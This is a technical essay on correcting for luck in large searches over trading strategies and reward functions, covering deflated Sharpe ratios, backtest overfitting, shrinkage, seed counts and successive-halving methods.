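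Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016) that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". They said researchers had tried so many signals that a t-statistic of 2 was no longer good evidence, and that a new signal should need more than 3. Among 1,000 worthless signals, about 46 would pass the lower threshold by luck and about 3 would pass the higher one.

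Raising the required t-statistic from 2 to 3 also means a strategy needs a much longer track record. A strategy's t-statistic is roughly its yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. With a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it reaches 2 after 16 years and 3 after 36.

Harvey and colleagues collected 296 published signals that had passed the usual test and applied several corrections for the number of tests. Between 80 and 158 of the signals then failed, depending on the correction. The highest count, just over half, came from the Bonferroni correction, which is designed to keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%.

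Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board, who also co-wrote both bulk-mining studies, replied in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2021) that a signal can fail a strict test and still be real. If none of the 29,000 mined ratios predicted anything, about 5% would have t-statistics beyond 2 in either direction. He found that 33% did, so luck can account for at most 5 out of every 33 such results, or 15%.

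He then tightened the limit by looking at the ratios with the weakest results. If the data were pure noise, 38.3% of t-statistics would fall between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 21.5% of the ratios were in that range. Even if all of those were worthless, worthless ratios could make up at most 56% of the total (21.5 divided by 38.3). That lowers the limit on false findings from 15% to 9%.

To apply this to published research, Chen assumes that economists find significant signals at least as often as a program that divides accounting items blindly. He also simulated the model that Harvey and colleagues fitted to their own data, and again got about 9% for signals with t-statistics above 2. On his reading, the two sides have similar estimates, and the disagreement comes from calling every signal that fails a strict test "false".

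The 9% comes from portfolios that give every company equal weight, so small companies have a lot of influence. When Chen weighted companies by market value, only 11% of the ratios passed, and up to 41% of those could be false. To count as "true" in this debate, a signal only needs a real average return above zero during the sample. Chen cites other research that found published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs.

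Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, responded to an earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which only 35% of signals had significant returns when retested. Their own figure is 82.4%, and they show how they got from one to the other:

| Step | Share of signals that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more signals and different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
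| Leave out signals that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Subtract the return that comes from exposure to the whole market | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for many tests | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with their own Bayesian model | 82.4% |

Their model starts by assuming that each signal's market-adjusted return is zero, then updates on all the signals together. It pulls individual estimates toward zero, but a signal gains support if similar ones also did well or if it worked in other countries. They used 153 signals in 93 countries and sorted them into 13 themes. Because many signals are versions of the same idea, having more of them can strengthen the evidence.

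The model also predicts that returns will fall after publication, since the best estimate of a signal's true return lies between zero and the original result. The actual fall was somewhat larger than predicted. The three authors say trading or data mining could explain the extra fall. Two of them work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar signals.

Most of the increase from 35% to 82.4% comes from choices about which signals to count and how to measure their returns, not from luck. The standard correction for multiple testing lowers the figure by only about 7 points. People who quote very different figures for the share of bad signals may therefore be answering different questions.

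In *Lucky factors* (2021), Harvey and Liu still warn that with so many candidates, some could have worked only by luck. Nobody in the dispute denies this, but a strict rule can also reject signals that keep working, as Chen and Dim showed. They sorted their portfolios into groups by past performance and found five groups that went on to earn at least 3% a year. The correction that Harvey and colleagues recommend would have accepted only one of the five. A more lenient method, which first estimates how many candidates are worthless, accepted four.

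### Whether most candidates are spurious

The share of spurious candidates depends on where they come from. All the ticker portfolios are presumably worthless. Among the accounting ratios, at most 56% are worthless when companies are weighted equally and at most 87% when they are weighted by market value, and the true shares could be much lower. A trader who works with large companies can reasonably start by assuming that most candidates are spurious, but the evidence doesn't establish this for accounting ratios in general.

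This also explains a surprising claim by Chen and colleagues, that the amount of data mining doesn't matter. The claim applies to a search that keeps every candidate above a fixed threshold. If someone mines ten times as many candidates of the same quality, ten times as many will pass, but the share of false ones among them stays the same. With accounting ratios that share is only part of the total, while with tickers it is all of them. The amount of mining does matter to a researcher who keeps only the best candidate, because the luckiest of 10,000 has usually had more luck than the luckiest of 1,000.

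Chen's calculation doesn't apply directly to the formulas in FactorBench. His program made every possible ratio without looking at returns, so he knew how many should pass by luck. Genetic programming in FactorBench went through 40 generations of 1,000 formulas, bred each generation from high scorers and returned at most 20 formulas. After such a search, far more than 5% of worthless formulas can pass a test on the training data. The test-period results show that the selected formulas were weak on average, but not what share were worthless.

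Reward searches have the same difficulty, since most build each round on the winners of the last. But they may start with better candidates. The success rates of the eight button-pressing rewards, for example, were so far apart that the differences are unlikely to be all noise. A designer who assumed that nearly every reward was spurious might throw away good ones, just as the strict correction did with four of Chen and Dim's five groups. To estimate the share of spurious rewards in a particular search, the designer needs the scores of all candidates, including those that failed.

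## Counting the candidates and correcting the best score

The more candidates a search tries, the more luck adds to the winning score, so correcting that score starts with a list of every trial, including the failures. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, show that with five years of daily prices, someone who tries more than 45 versions of a worthless strategy is likely to find one with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 or more. They add that papers and investment proposals almost never disclose the number of trials.

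### Keeping the record

López de Prado and Lewis (2018) say in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* that researchers often hide their trials or never track them, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) describes disclosing the discarded results as the key to the problem.

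A language-model agent may run dozens of backtests before its user sees any results, which makes it easier to lose track of trials. But using an agent can also make it easier to keep a complete record. In the search described in *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026), the agent can test a trading strategy only through one program, which writes each test to a ledger, so nobody has to remember to log it. A reward search could likewise start every training run through a program that logs it.

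The record should include more than each candidate's final score. For a trading strategy, it should include the daily returns, which show how similar two strategies are. For a reward, it should include the code, the seed and the result on each test question or episode. It should also include crashed runs and reruns. If a designer reruns only the disappointing rewards and keeps the better result, each rerun gives those rewards another chance to score well by luck.

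### How many separate trials

Suppose a trader tests 100 formulas, made up of ten different formulas in ten versions each, with averages over 20 days, 21 days and so on. The versions of one formula buy nearly the same stocks on the same days, so when one has a lucky year, all ten do. The trader has had about ten chances to get lucky, so a correction for 100 would be too harsh.

López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number of trials by grouping strategies. They convert the correlation ρ between each pair's returns into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated strategies and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. They then treat two strategies as close if they have similar distances to the rest of the set.

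A standard clustering program sorts the strategies into two groups, then three, and so on. For each grouping, the researchers check how much closer the strategies are to their own group than to the next nearest one, and they keep the grouping that does best. They then re-sort any groups that did worse than average. The final number of groups is the effective number of trials.

In simulations with 20 to 160 strategies, this often recovered the right number of groups. But the simulated strategies formed clear blocks, and real ones overlap in messier ways.

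### How high luck alone can reach

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues proved a formula for the best score to expect from *N* independent scores that are pure noise. In standard deviations above the average, it is approximately:

$$E_N \approx (1-\gamma)\,a+\gamma\,b, \qquad a=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right), \quad b=\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)$$

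Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the values below it, *e* is about 2.718, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. So *a* is the level that one noise score in *N* exceeds, and *b* is the level that one in 2.7*N* exceeds. The expected best score is a weighted average of *a* and *b*.

For 100 trials, the two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The last column below converts the expected best into a yearly Sharpe ratio for worthless strategies over five years, where the standard error is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

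| Independent trials | One in *N* exceeds | One in 2.7*N* exceeds | Expected best | As a five-year Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.68 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 1.73 |

For 45 trials the expected best is a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, which is where the limit of 45 versions comes from.

As the number of trials grows, the expected best score rises quickly at first and then slowly. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises it by only about half. Noise matters more, because halving the standard deviation of the scores halves the advantage from luck.

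### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a test. The luck threshold SR₀ is the expected best multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, √*V*. The test measures how far the winner's ratio is above the threshold, relative to its own uncertainty:

$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\,E_N \qquad\qquad \text{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{k-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^{2}}}\right)$$

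Here *T* is the number of returns, and the Sharpe ratios are for a single period, such as a day. The skewness *s* is negative for a strategy with occasional large losses, and the kurtosis *k* is high for one with many extreme days. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the ratio less certain and lower the result. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the denominator is close to 1, and the result is roughly Φ(*d*√*y*), where *d* is the difference between the yearly Sharpe ratios and *y* is the number of years.

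López de Prado and Lewis require a deflated value above 0.95, which they treat as a 5% significance level. To allow for similar strategies, they group them, use the number of groups as *N*, and merge each group into one return series before calculating *V*.

A deflated value of 0.95 doesn't mean the strategy has a 95% chance of being good. That chance also depends on how many good strategies were in the search. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this confusion among five common errors in using the ratio.

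### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another way to check a search is to see whether its winners keep winning when the data changes. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, do this by dividing the same data in many different ways:

1. Put the returns of all *N* strategies in a table, with one column per strategy and one row per day.
2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of consecutive days, usually 16.
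3. Choose half the blocks as in-sample data and use the rest as out-of-sample data. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the best in-sample score and see where it ranks out of sample.
5. Count how often it ranks at or below the median. That share is the probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO.

The paper demonstrates this by testing 8,800 trading rules on 1,000 days of random prices. The rules differed in the day of the month to buy, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that didn't account for the other 8,799 gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The PBO was 55%. When the researchers added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

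Bailey and colleagues suggest the customary cutoff, which is to reject anything with a PBO above 5%. That cutoff would also have rejected the rule that found the real pattern.

PBO only compares strategies with each other. If all of them are good and perform about equally well, PBO will be high because the winner changes from one split to the next. If most of them lose money, a mediocre strategy can stay near the top and produce a low PBO. A researcher can therefore lower PBO by adding strategies that are bound to fail. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using PBO to choose a strategy, since the search would then overfit to PBO.

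They make an exception to logging everything, and it matters for reward search. When a search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, the table should include only its final result. A reward search with five rounds of eight candidates would then supply one column, so the designer would have to repeat the whole search many times to fill a table. The intermediate candidates still belong in the record, because each was another chance to get a high score by luck.

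### Which error to limit

Corrections for multiple testing usually start with a p-value, the chance that a worthless strategy would do at least as well as the one observed. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) gives an example with six strategies whose p-values are 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. The usual requirement is a p-value below 0.05.

| Correction | What it limits | Strategies that pass |
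|---|---|---|
| None | The chance of a false discovery in one test | 5 |
| Bonferroni | The chance of even one false discovery among all the tests | 1 |
| Holm | The same as Bonferroni | 2 |
| Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli | The average share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass | 4 |

Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, stopping at the first failure. This gives the same protection as Bonferroni and discards fewer good strategies. The last method controls the false discovery rate, which lets some worthless strategies pass as long as they are, on average, a small share of those that pass.

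Harvey and Liu also convert the corrected p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. A ratio of 0.75 over 20 years falls to 0.32 if it was the best of 200 independent tests. They found that halving every backtested ratio, as many investors do, is too lenient for weak strategies and too harsh for strong ones. With 50 tests, the ratio for a strategy based on companies' earnings drops from 0.43 to 0.21, while the ratio for one that favors low-risk stocks drops only from 0.78 to 0.72.

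The Reality Check, which the economist Halbert White introduced in 2000, tests only whether the best candidate beats a benchmark. It limits the chance of a false positive when no candidate beats the benchmark. Chen and Dim use the same idea as one step in a more complicated test. They subtract each strategy's average return, so that any remaining success is luck. Then they draw months at random, allowing repeats, and record the largest t-statistic of any strategy. They repeat this 2,000 times and set the hurdle at the level that only 5% of the recorded t-statistics exceed. Each draw uses the same months for every strategy, which preserves the similarities between strategies, so they don't have to estimate an effective number of trials.

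Finance researchers disagree about which error matters most. Harvey and Liu prefer to control the false discovery rate. They think ruling out every error is better suited to a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic. López de Prado and Lewis reply that investors usually see only the best strategy out of millions. They compare this to a carmaker that builds one car for everybody to use, where a low average defect rate doesn't help if that car is defective.

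Each side is right about a different situation. A firm that combines thousands of alphas can tolerate some worthless ones, but a designer who will train a model on one reward is in a position closer to the carmaker's.

### An agent's 102 trials

Gencay applied several of these methods to a search by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model proposed 100 strategies for trading the stocks of 453 large American companies, and 99 were valid. The search used prices from 2017 to 2021 and had no access to results from 2022 to 2025. A few reference strategies brought the ledger to 102 trials.

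The best strategy was to bet that recent price moves would reverse, taking trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69 in the design years, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the stocks. The luck threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. The strategy exceeded it by 0.48, which over five years gives a deflated value of 0.86, below the required 0.95. In the held-out years its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7% over four years, while buying and holding earned 40.8%.

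The later result seems to support the test, but the 0.86 depends heavily on how Gencay counted trials. He counted all 99 strategies separately, although they used only 22 different combinations of features. With 22 trials and the same spread, the threshold would be about 0.93 and the deflated value about 0.96, just enough to pass. But 22 may be too low, because some strategies with the same features had different settings, and regrouping the strategies would also change the spread.

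The strategy would have passed a Bonferroni correction even with all 102 trials counted. A ratio of 1.69 over five years has a p-value of about 0.00016, or 0.016 after multiplying by 102. The strategy needed a ratio of about 1.56 to pass Bonferroni, but about 1.95 to reach a deflated value of 0.95. The deflated ratio is stricter because the winner has to beat the average best result from luck by a margin for error. If all 102 strategies had been worthless and independent, the best would have reached 1.95 less than 0.1% of the time, so the 0.95 bar was much stricter here than a 5% significance level.

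The PBO was only 0.01, which would normally suggest very little overfitting. Gencay explains that most of the other strategies lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank even as its advantage disappeared. The PBO was also low because every block in the calculation came from 2017 to 2021, and a strategy that was lucky throughout those five years would do well in nearly any half of them. PBO can reveal that a winner depends on a few good months, but not that it was lucky for the whole period.

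Gencay points out that failing the 0.95 bar doesn't prove a strategy is worthless. He repeated the search five times with 18 trials each. All five winners made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but their deflated values were only 0.15 to 0.29. Buying and holding had a ratio of 0.60 in those years, so the winners may just have risen with the market. Even the 0.18 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.14.

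The correction also deals only with luck, and a strategy that Gencay had deliberately given the next day's returns passed easily.

He thinks the same approach would suit any agent that searches for solutions and reports its best one. For a coding agent, for example, he suggests judging its results on hidden tests against the number of patches it tried on the visible ones. But he says he hasn't tested the approach outside finance.

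### What counts as luck in a reward search

The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the spread of scores across trials as its unit of luck. In Gencay's search that was reasonable. His threshold implies that the 102 ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, and luck alone would produce about 0.45 over five years. (Strategies with similar trades share some of their luck, so the real differences may be larger than this suggests.)

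Rewards can differ much more in true quality, as the eight button-pressing rewards seem to have. A formula that treated all of that spread as luck would set the threshold far too high.

In a hypothetical search over 50 rewards, the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and retraining on the same reward with a new seed moves the score by a standard deviation of 0.03. If each reward gets one run, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.03²), or 0.058. The expected best of 50 is 2.28 standard deviations above the average, so the finance formula puts the luck threshold at 0.133 above the average score. But the best reward's observed score, which includes both real quality and luck, will also be 0.133 above the average on average. The best reward would therefore usually fail the test, even though about three quarters of its lead is real.

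Using the seed noise of 0.03 instead gives a threshold of 0.068. A designer can estimate the seed noise by training several times on the same reward. This takes more than two or three runs, because with three seeds the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. If seed noise is similar across rewards, the designer can pool estimates from several rewards.

To correct for seed noise, the designer should also count every training run, rather than count a group of similar rewards once. Similar trading formulas share their luck because they are tested on the same past prices, but training luck varies with the seed, even for identical reward programs. Ten near-copies of a reward therefore give the search about ten chances at a lucky run.

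A PBO table for rewards could have a column for each reward and a row for each test question. But if each reward has only one training run, a lucky run will raise its scores on every half of the questions, and the PBO will look low. Gencay's five years of prices have the same weakness. Using seeds as rows would fix the problem for rewards, if the designer can run enough of them.

Finally, a worthless trading strategy naturally scores a Sharpe ratio of zero. Reward functions have no such zero point, so a designer needs a baseline, such as the score from the same amount of training on the existing hand-written reward.

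### Shrinking the scores

A designer usually wants to know how good the winning reward is, not just whether it passes. Shrinkage estimates this by pulling each score toward the average.

Suppose a reward's average score over *n* seeds is *r* = μ + ε, where μ is its true score and ε is luck. Across rewards, the true scores vary around an average *m* with variance τ². One run's luck has variance σ², so the average of *n* runs has luck with variance σ²/*n*. The best straight-line prediction of μ from *r* has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of *r*. Luck is unrelated to true quality, so the covariance is τ² and the variance is τ² + σ²/*n*. This gives:

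$$\hat{\mu}=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,(r-m)$$

The fraction is the share of a reward's lead over the average score that the designer should expect to be real. In the invented search, τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.03, so the fraction is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0009), or 0.74, with one seed and 0.93 with five. If the average score is 0.60 and the winner scored 0.72, the winner's estimated true score is 0.69 with one seed and 0.71 with five.

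The designer estimates τ² by subtracting the luck variance σ²/*n* from the variance of the observed scores. The calculation has to include the failed candidates, because leaving them out makes the average too high and distorts the spread.

Chen and Dim's shrinkage formula for trading strategies is a special case. They measure performance in t-statistics, for which the luck variance is 1, and shrink toward zero, so the fraction of each t-statistic that remains is 1 minus 1 divided by the variance of the t-statistics. If that variance is 1, luck explains all the variation and every estimate becomes zero. If it is 4, three quarters of each t-statistic remains. For accounting strategies that gave large companies more weight, they shrank the most extreme past returns from about −8% and +9% a year to about −3% and +2%. Their full method fits a mixture of two bell curves to each type of strategy,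 to allow for a few exceptional ones.

The simple formula also gives a rough estimate for Gencay's winner. With a spread of 0.48 and luck of 0.45, it keeps a fraction of about 0.12, which shrinks the ratio from 1.69 to about 0.2. The later result was 0.18, but it is uncertain enough that the close match is partly a coincidence. The calculation also treats the strategies as independent and shrinks the ratio toward zero, even though most of the strategies lost money.

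Chen and Dim proved that when all the scores are equally noisy and the candidates come from the same population, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. If the noise differs, the ranking can change. In the invented search, one reward's score of 0.72 on a single seed shrinks to 0.688, while another's average of 0.70 over five seeds shrinks to 0.693, so the second reward becomes the better choice.

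Shrinkage and a strict hurdle can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the existing reward in the invented search has a known true score of 0.65, and the new one scored 0.72 on one seed. The lead of 0.07 is 2.3 times the seed noise, for a p-value of about 0.01. Multiplying by 50 for the Bonferroni correction gives 0.49, so the new reward falls far short of significance. Under the shrinkage model, its true score is estimated at 0.688 with a standard deviation of 0.026, so it has about a 93% chance of being better than the existing one. A designer who can easily switch back should probably try it.

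Unlike Bonferroni, shrinkage uses the other 49 scores to estimate how much rewards differ, so it depends on that estimate being right. If the true scores don't follow a bell curve, or the designer has underestimated the seed noise, the 93% will be wrong. Pooling rewards from different rounds is also a problem, because their average quality may rise as the search goes on. A designer can shrink each round toward its own average, but with only eight rewards in a round, both that average and the spread around it will be rough estimates.

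## Deciding how much testing each candidate gets

Shrinkage makes better use of noisy scores, but designers would usually prefer less noisy ones. Traders have to wait for more data, but a designer who doubts a reward function's score can use more computing time to train with it again, using new seeds, other tasks or other models.

### What waiting costs a trader

A strategy's t-statistic grows with the square root of time, so a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data for its expected t-statistic to reach 2 (0.6 × √11 is 1.99). Even then, the measured value will fall below 2 about half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the trader needs about 22 years of data.

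Gencay ran some of his tests on a nine-year held-out period, which is long enough to confirm a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7 or higher. One strategy held each of 39 funds only while its price was trending upward. It earned 55% over the nine years, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the same years, so a profit on new data isn't strong evidence of skill either. Gencay points out that a firm making thousands of trades a day can gather enough evidence in months, while slower strategies need decades or many separate markets.

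### How many training runs a comparison needs

The same kind of calculation works for rewards, with training runs in place of years. Suppose a designer trains *n* times on each of two rewards, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A test reports a difference if the observed gap is more than *z*₁ standard errors. To pass reliably, the true gap δ has to be larger than that by a further *z*₂ standard errors, which gives:

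$$n \approx \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

At the usual 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and for 80% power *z*₂ is 0.84. With the previous section's seed noise of 0.03 and a true difference of 0.02, both invented figures, each reward needs about 36 runs. A Bonferroni correction for 50 comparisons raises *z*₁ to 3.29 and the number of runs per reward to about 77.

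| True difference | Runs per reward, one comparison | Runs per reward, 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 142 | 308 |
| 0.02 | 36 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 13 |

Comparing 50 new rewards with an existing one would take 3,927 runs if each of the 51 got 77 runs. At the speed of Ahmadi and colleagues' search, those runs would take more than four months on one graphics processor.

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the seed noise. If the noise were 0.05 instead of 0.03, a single comparison would take about 98 runs per reward to detect the same difference of 0.02.

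Researchers have often used five runs or fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed enough that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar example, in which two algorithms with the same true performance differed "significantly" after five runs each (p = 0.031). Small samples also miss real differences. In the invented example, five runs per reward would detect the gap of 0.02 less than one time in five.

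However, picking the better of two rewards takes much less evidence than proving it is better. With a gap of 0.02, the better reward will score higher 68% of the time after one run each and 85% after five. If the designer picks the wrong one, the loss is only 0.02. The full 36 or 77 runs make sense for a published claim, or for a reward that will be hard to replace.

Extra seeds also can't fix a test that is too small. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models with reinforcement learning, mentions an evaluation in which the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. If a model answers about 60% of questions correctly, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500. Two models tested on the same questions share some of that error, but retraining either model won't remove it. The designer needs more questions,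 or more tasks if the reward has to work on more than one.

### Successive halving

Most candidates need far fewer than 77 runs, because many are bad enough to reject after a brief test. Successive halving is a simple way to reject them early. It divides the total budget equally between rounds, divides each round's share equally between the surviving candidates, and drops the worse half after each round. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) applied it to choosing training settings.

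For example, a designer might have 16 rewards and enough computing time for 6.4 million training steps. Getting from 16 rewards to one takes four rounds, so each round gets 1.6 million steps.

| Round | Rewards in the round | New steps for each | Total steps for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

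The two finalists each train for 1.5 million steps. Training all 16 rewards for that long would take 24 million steps, almost four times the budget. Splitting the budget equally would give each reward only 400,000 steps.

Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that the method finds the best candidate if the budget is large enough. The budget needed depends on how quickly the scores settle. Two candidates are safe to compare once each score is within half the final gap between them of its final value, so candidates need longer runs when their final scores are close or their scores settle slowly.

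The proof treats each candidate's final score as fixed. When the candidates are reward functions, a lucky seed can give a run a high final score, so this kind of halving finds the best run, which may not come from the best reward. The designer can deal with this by using new seeds in the later rounds. If one complete run replaces each block of 100,000 steps in the table, each finalist gets 15 runs, and the search takes 64 runs instead of the 240 needed to give every candidate 15. The finalists' early scores will still have some selection bias, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's score has to come from runs that weren't used to choose it.

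The designer also has to decide how many candidates to start with. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) recommends many candidates with short runs if quality shows early or most candidates are poor, and fewer candidates with longer runs if scores settle slowly or the candidates are close in quality. Because people rarely know which applies, the Hyperband algorithm tries several combinations of candidate count and run length. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the most aggressive combination starts 81 candidates on one unit of training each and keeps a third of them after every round. The most cautious gives five candidates the full 81 units from the start.

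### Choosing rewards while training

Successive halving never goes back to a candidate it has dropped. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible approach based on the bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide a limited number of plays between trying them all and returning to the best one so far.

In ORSO, each machine is a reward function with its own partly trained policy. A selection rule picks one reward, and ORSO trains that reward's policy for about a hundredth of a normal run and measures the result on the actual task. The rule then picks again. ORSO keeps the policy of a reward that falls behind, so its training can resume later.

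Zhang and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks with rewards written by GPT-4. With enough computing time for 15 full training runs, ORSO's policies scored 56% higher on average than those from a search that trained every candidate equally long. ORSO reached the level of human-written rewards about as quickly on one processor as the equal-time search did on up to eight.

The selection rule mattered more when there were more candidates. On a task with a four-legged robot and 48 or 96 rewards, rules that favored early leaders depended heavily on luck and on average didn't beat the human-written reward. Rules that kept exploring left too little time to train the good rewards. The most reliable rule estimates how far each reward's total score so far falls short of what the best possible policy would have earned, and divides training to keep those shortfalls equal. A bad reward's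 shortfall grows quickly, so it gets less training than a promising one.

Zhang and colleagues' new guarantee for this rule assumes that one reward has the highest accumulated score at every point in training. That rules out a reward that starts behind and overtakes the others later, which is the case a designer would worry about most. ORSO is also designed to produce one good policy, so a designer who wants to reuse the reward to train other models would still need to test it on new seeds.

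### From recordings to full training

Some tests need no training. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of testing to design rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowd without hitting anyone.

1. A language model writes eight rewards and revises them over ten generations, using recordings of 100 crowd scenes with ten robot paths each. Simple rules rank the paths by success, progress and collisions, and a reward scores well if it ranks them in a similar order. This takes a few minutes per generation on an ordinary processor.
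2. Each reward trains a small policy for 8,000 steps. The language model uses the results to revise the reward, and this repeats for 16 rounds.
3. Each reward trains a full policy for 10 million steps, with three rounds of revision.

EvoNav's final policies reached their destination 93.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for CARD and 89.4% for a hand-written reward. EvoNav took 9.2 hours of processor time and CARD took 36.

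Most of the improvement came before the full training. Rewards from the first two stages reached 92.9%, and the last stage added only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The last stage did reduce collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but the robot ran out of time more often.

Zhao and colleagues describe the early stages as filters that let only the most promising rewards through to full training. But their pseudocode keeps all eight rewards through every stage, so the quick early tests seem to save time by improving the candidates rather than eliminating them.

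Zhao and colleagues also say that short runs predict the results of full training. Their evidence is that the scores have a similar distribution at each stage. This doesn't show that the same rewards do well in both, since the distributions could match even if the ranking were reversed. The useful measure is the correlation between the rewards' ranks in short runs and in full ones, which they say they calculated but don't report.

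### When winners of small tests lose at full scale

A weak correlation between short-run scores and true quality matters less when short runs use little compute. If both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the reward that scores highest of 50 in short runs will average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean at full scale. The best of five rewards, each tested perfectly, will average about 1.2. So the designer would do better to give fewer rewards the full test, unless a short run uses less than a tenth as much compute.

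A designer can estimate the correlation between short-run and full-training rankings by fully training both the leaders from the short runs and some of the rewards that did badly. With only ten rewards, the estimate will be rough, because even unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of 0.3 or more, positive or negative.

The search that produced the Lion optimizer had a much larger gap between its tests and the intended use. An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's weights during training. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better one by making random changes to short programs, starting from AdamW, the standard choice. Each test took at most 20 minutes on one chip, but they wanted an optimizer for training jobs more than 10,000 times as large.

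As the search went on, scores on the small tasks kept rising, but performance on larger tasks eventually began to fall. Chen, Liang and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. It started about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, those in which it started later tended to find optimizers that worked better on the larger tasks.

They handled this by testing programs in stages. Programs that did well on the small tasks moved on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there moved on to one 100 times larger. They then simplified the chosen program by removing steps that made little difference, on the theory that simpler programs are more likely to work on other tasks.

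Lion beat AdamW on many image tasks, by up to 2 percentage points of accuracy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, still lists as an open question whether optimizers found on small tasks transfer to training large language models, and recommends testing them at several sizes.

The funnel also suits reward functions, but its larger stages should change the conditions that will differ in real use. If a developer searches with a small language model and plans to train a large one, running more seeds on the small model will only make the results for the small model more precise.

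### Counting the cost of the search

Researchers usually compare search methods by giving each the same number of candidates, which is misleading if some methods use more tokens per candidate. Oved, Pony and colleagues measured this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026) for three evolutionary methods on five programming and mathematics problems. They compared records of 600 searches with 8,000 programs per problem that the same language model wrote without seeing earlier attempts.

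Each evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, largely because the prompt included earlier programs, while each independent candidate used about 4,000 to 6,000. When both approaches had the same number of tokens, evolution was at most 5% ahead in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and problem, and slightly behind in one of those 12. It was 23% to 28% ahead in the other three, all on a geometry problem where repeated small improvements continued to help.

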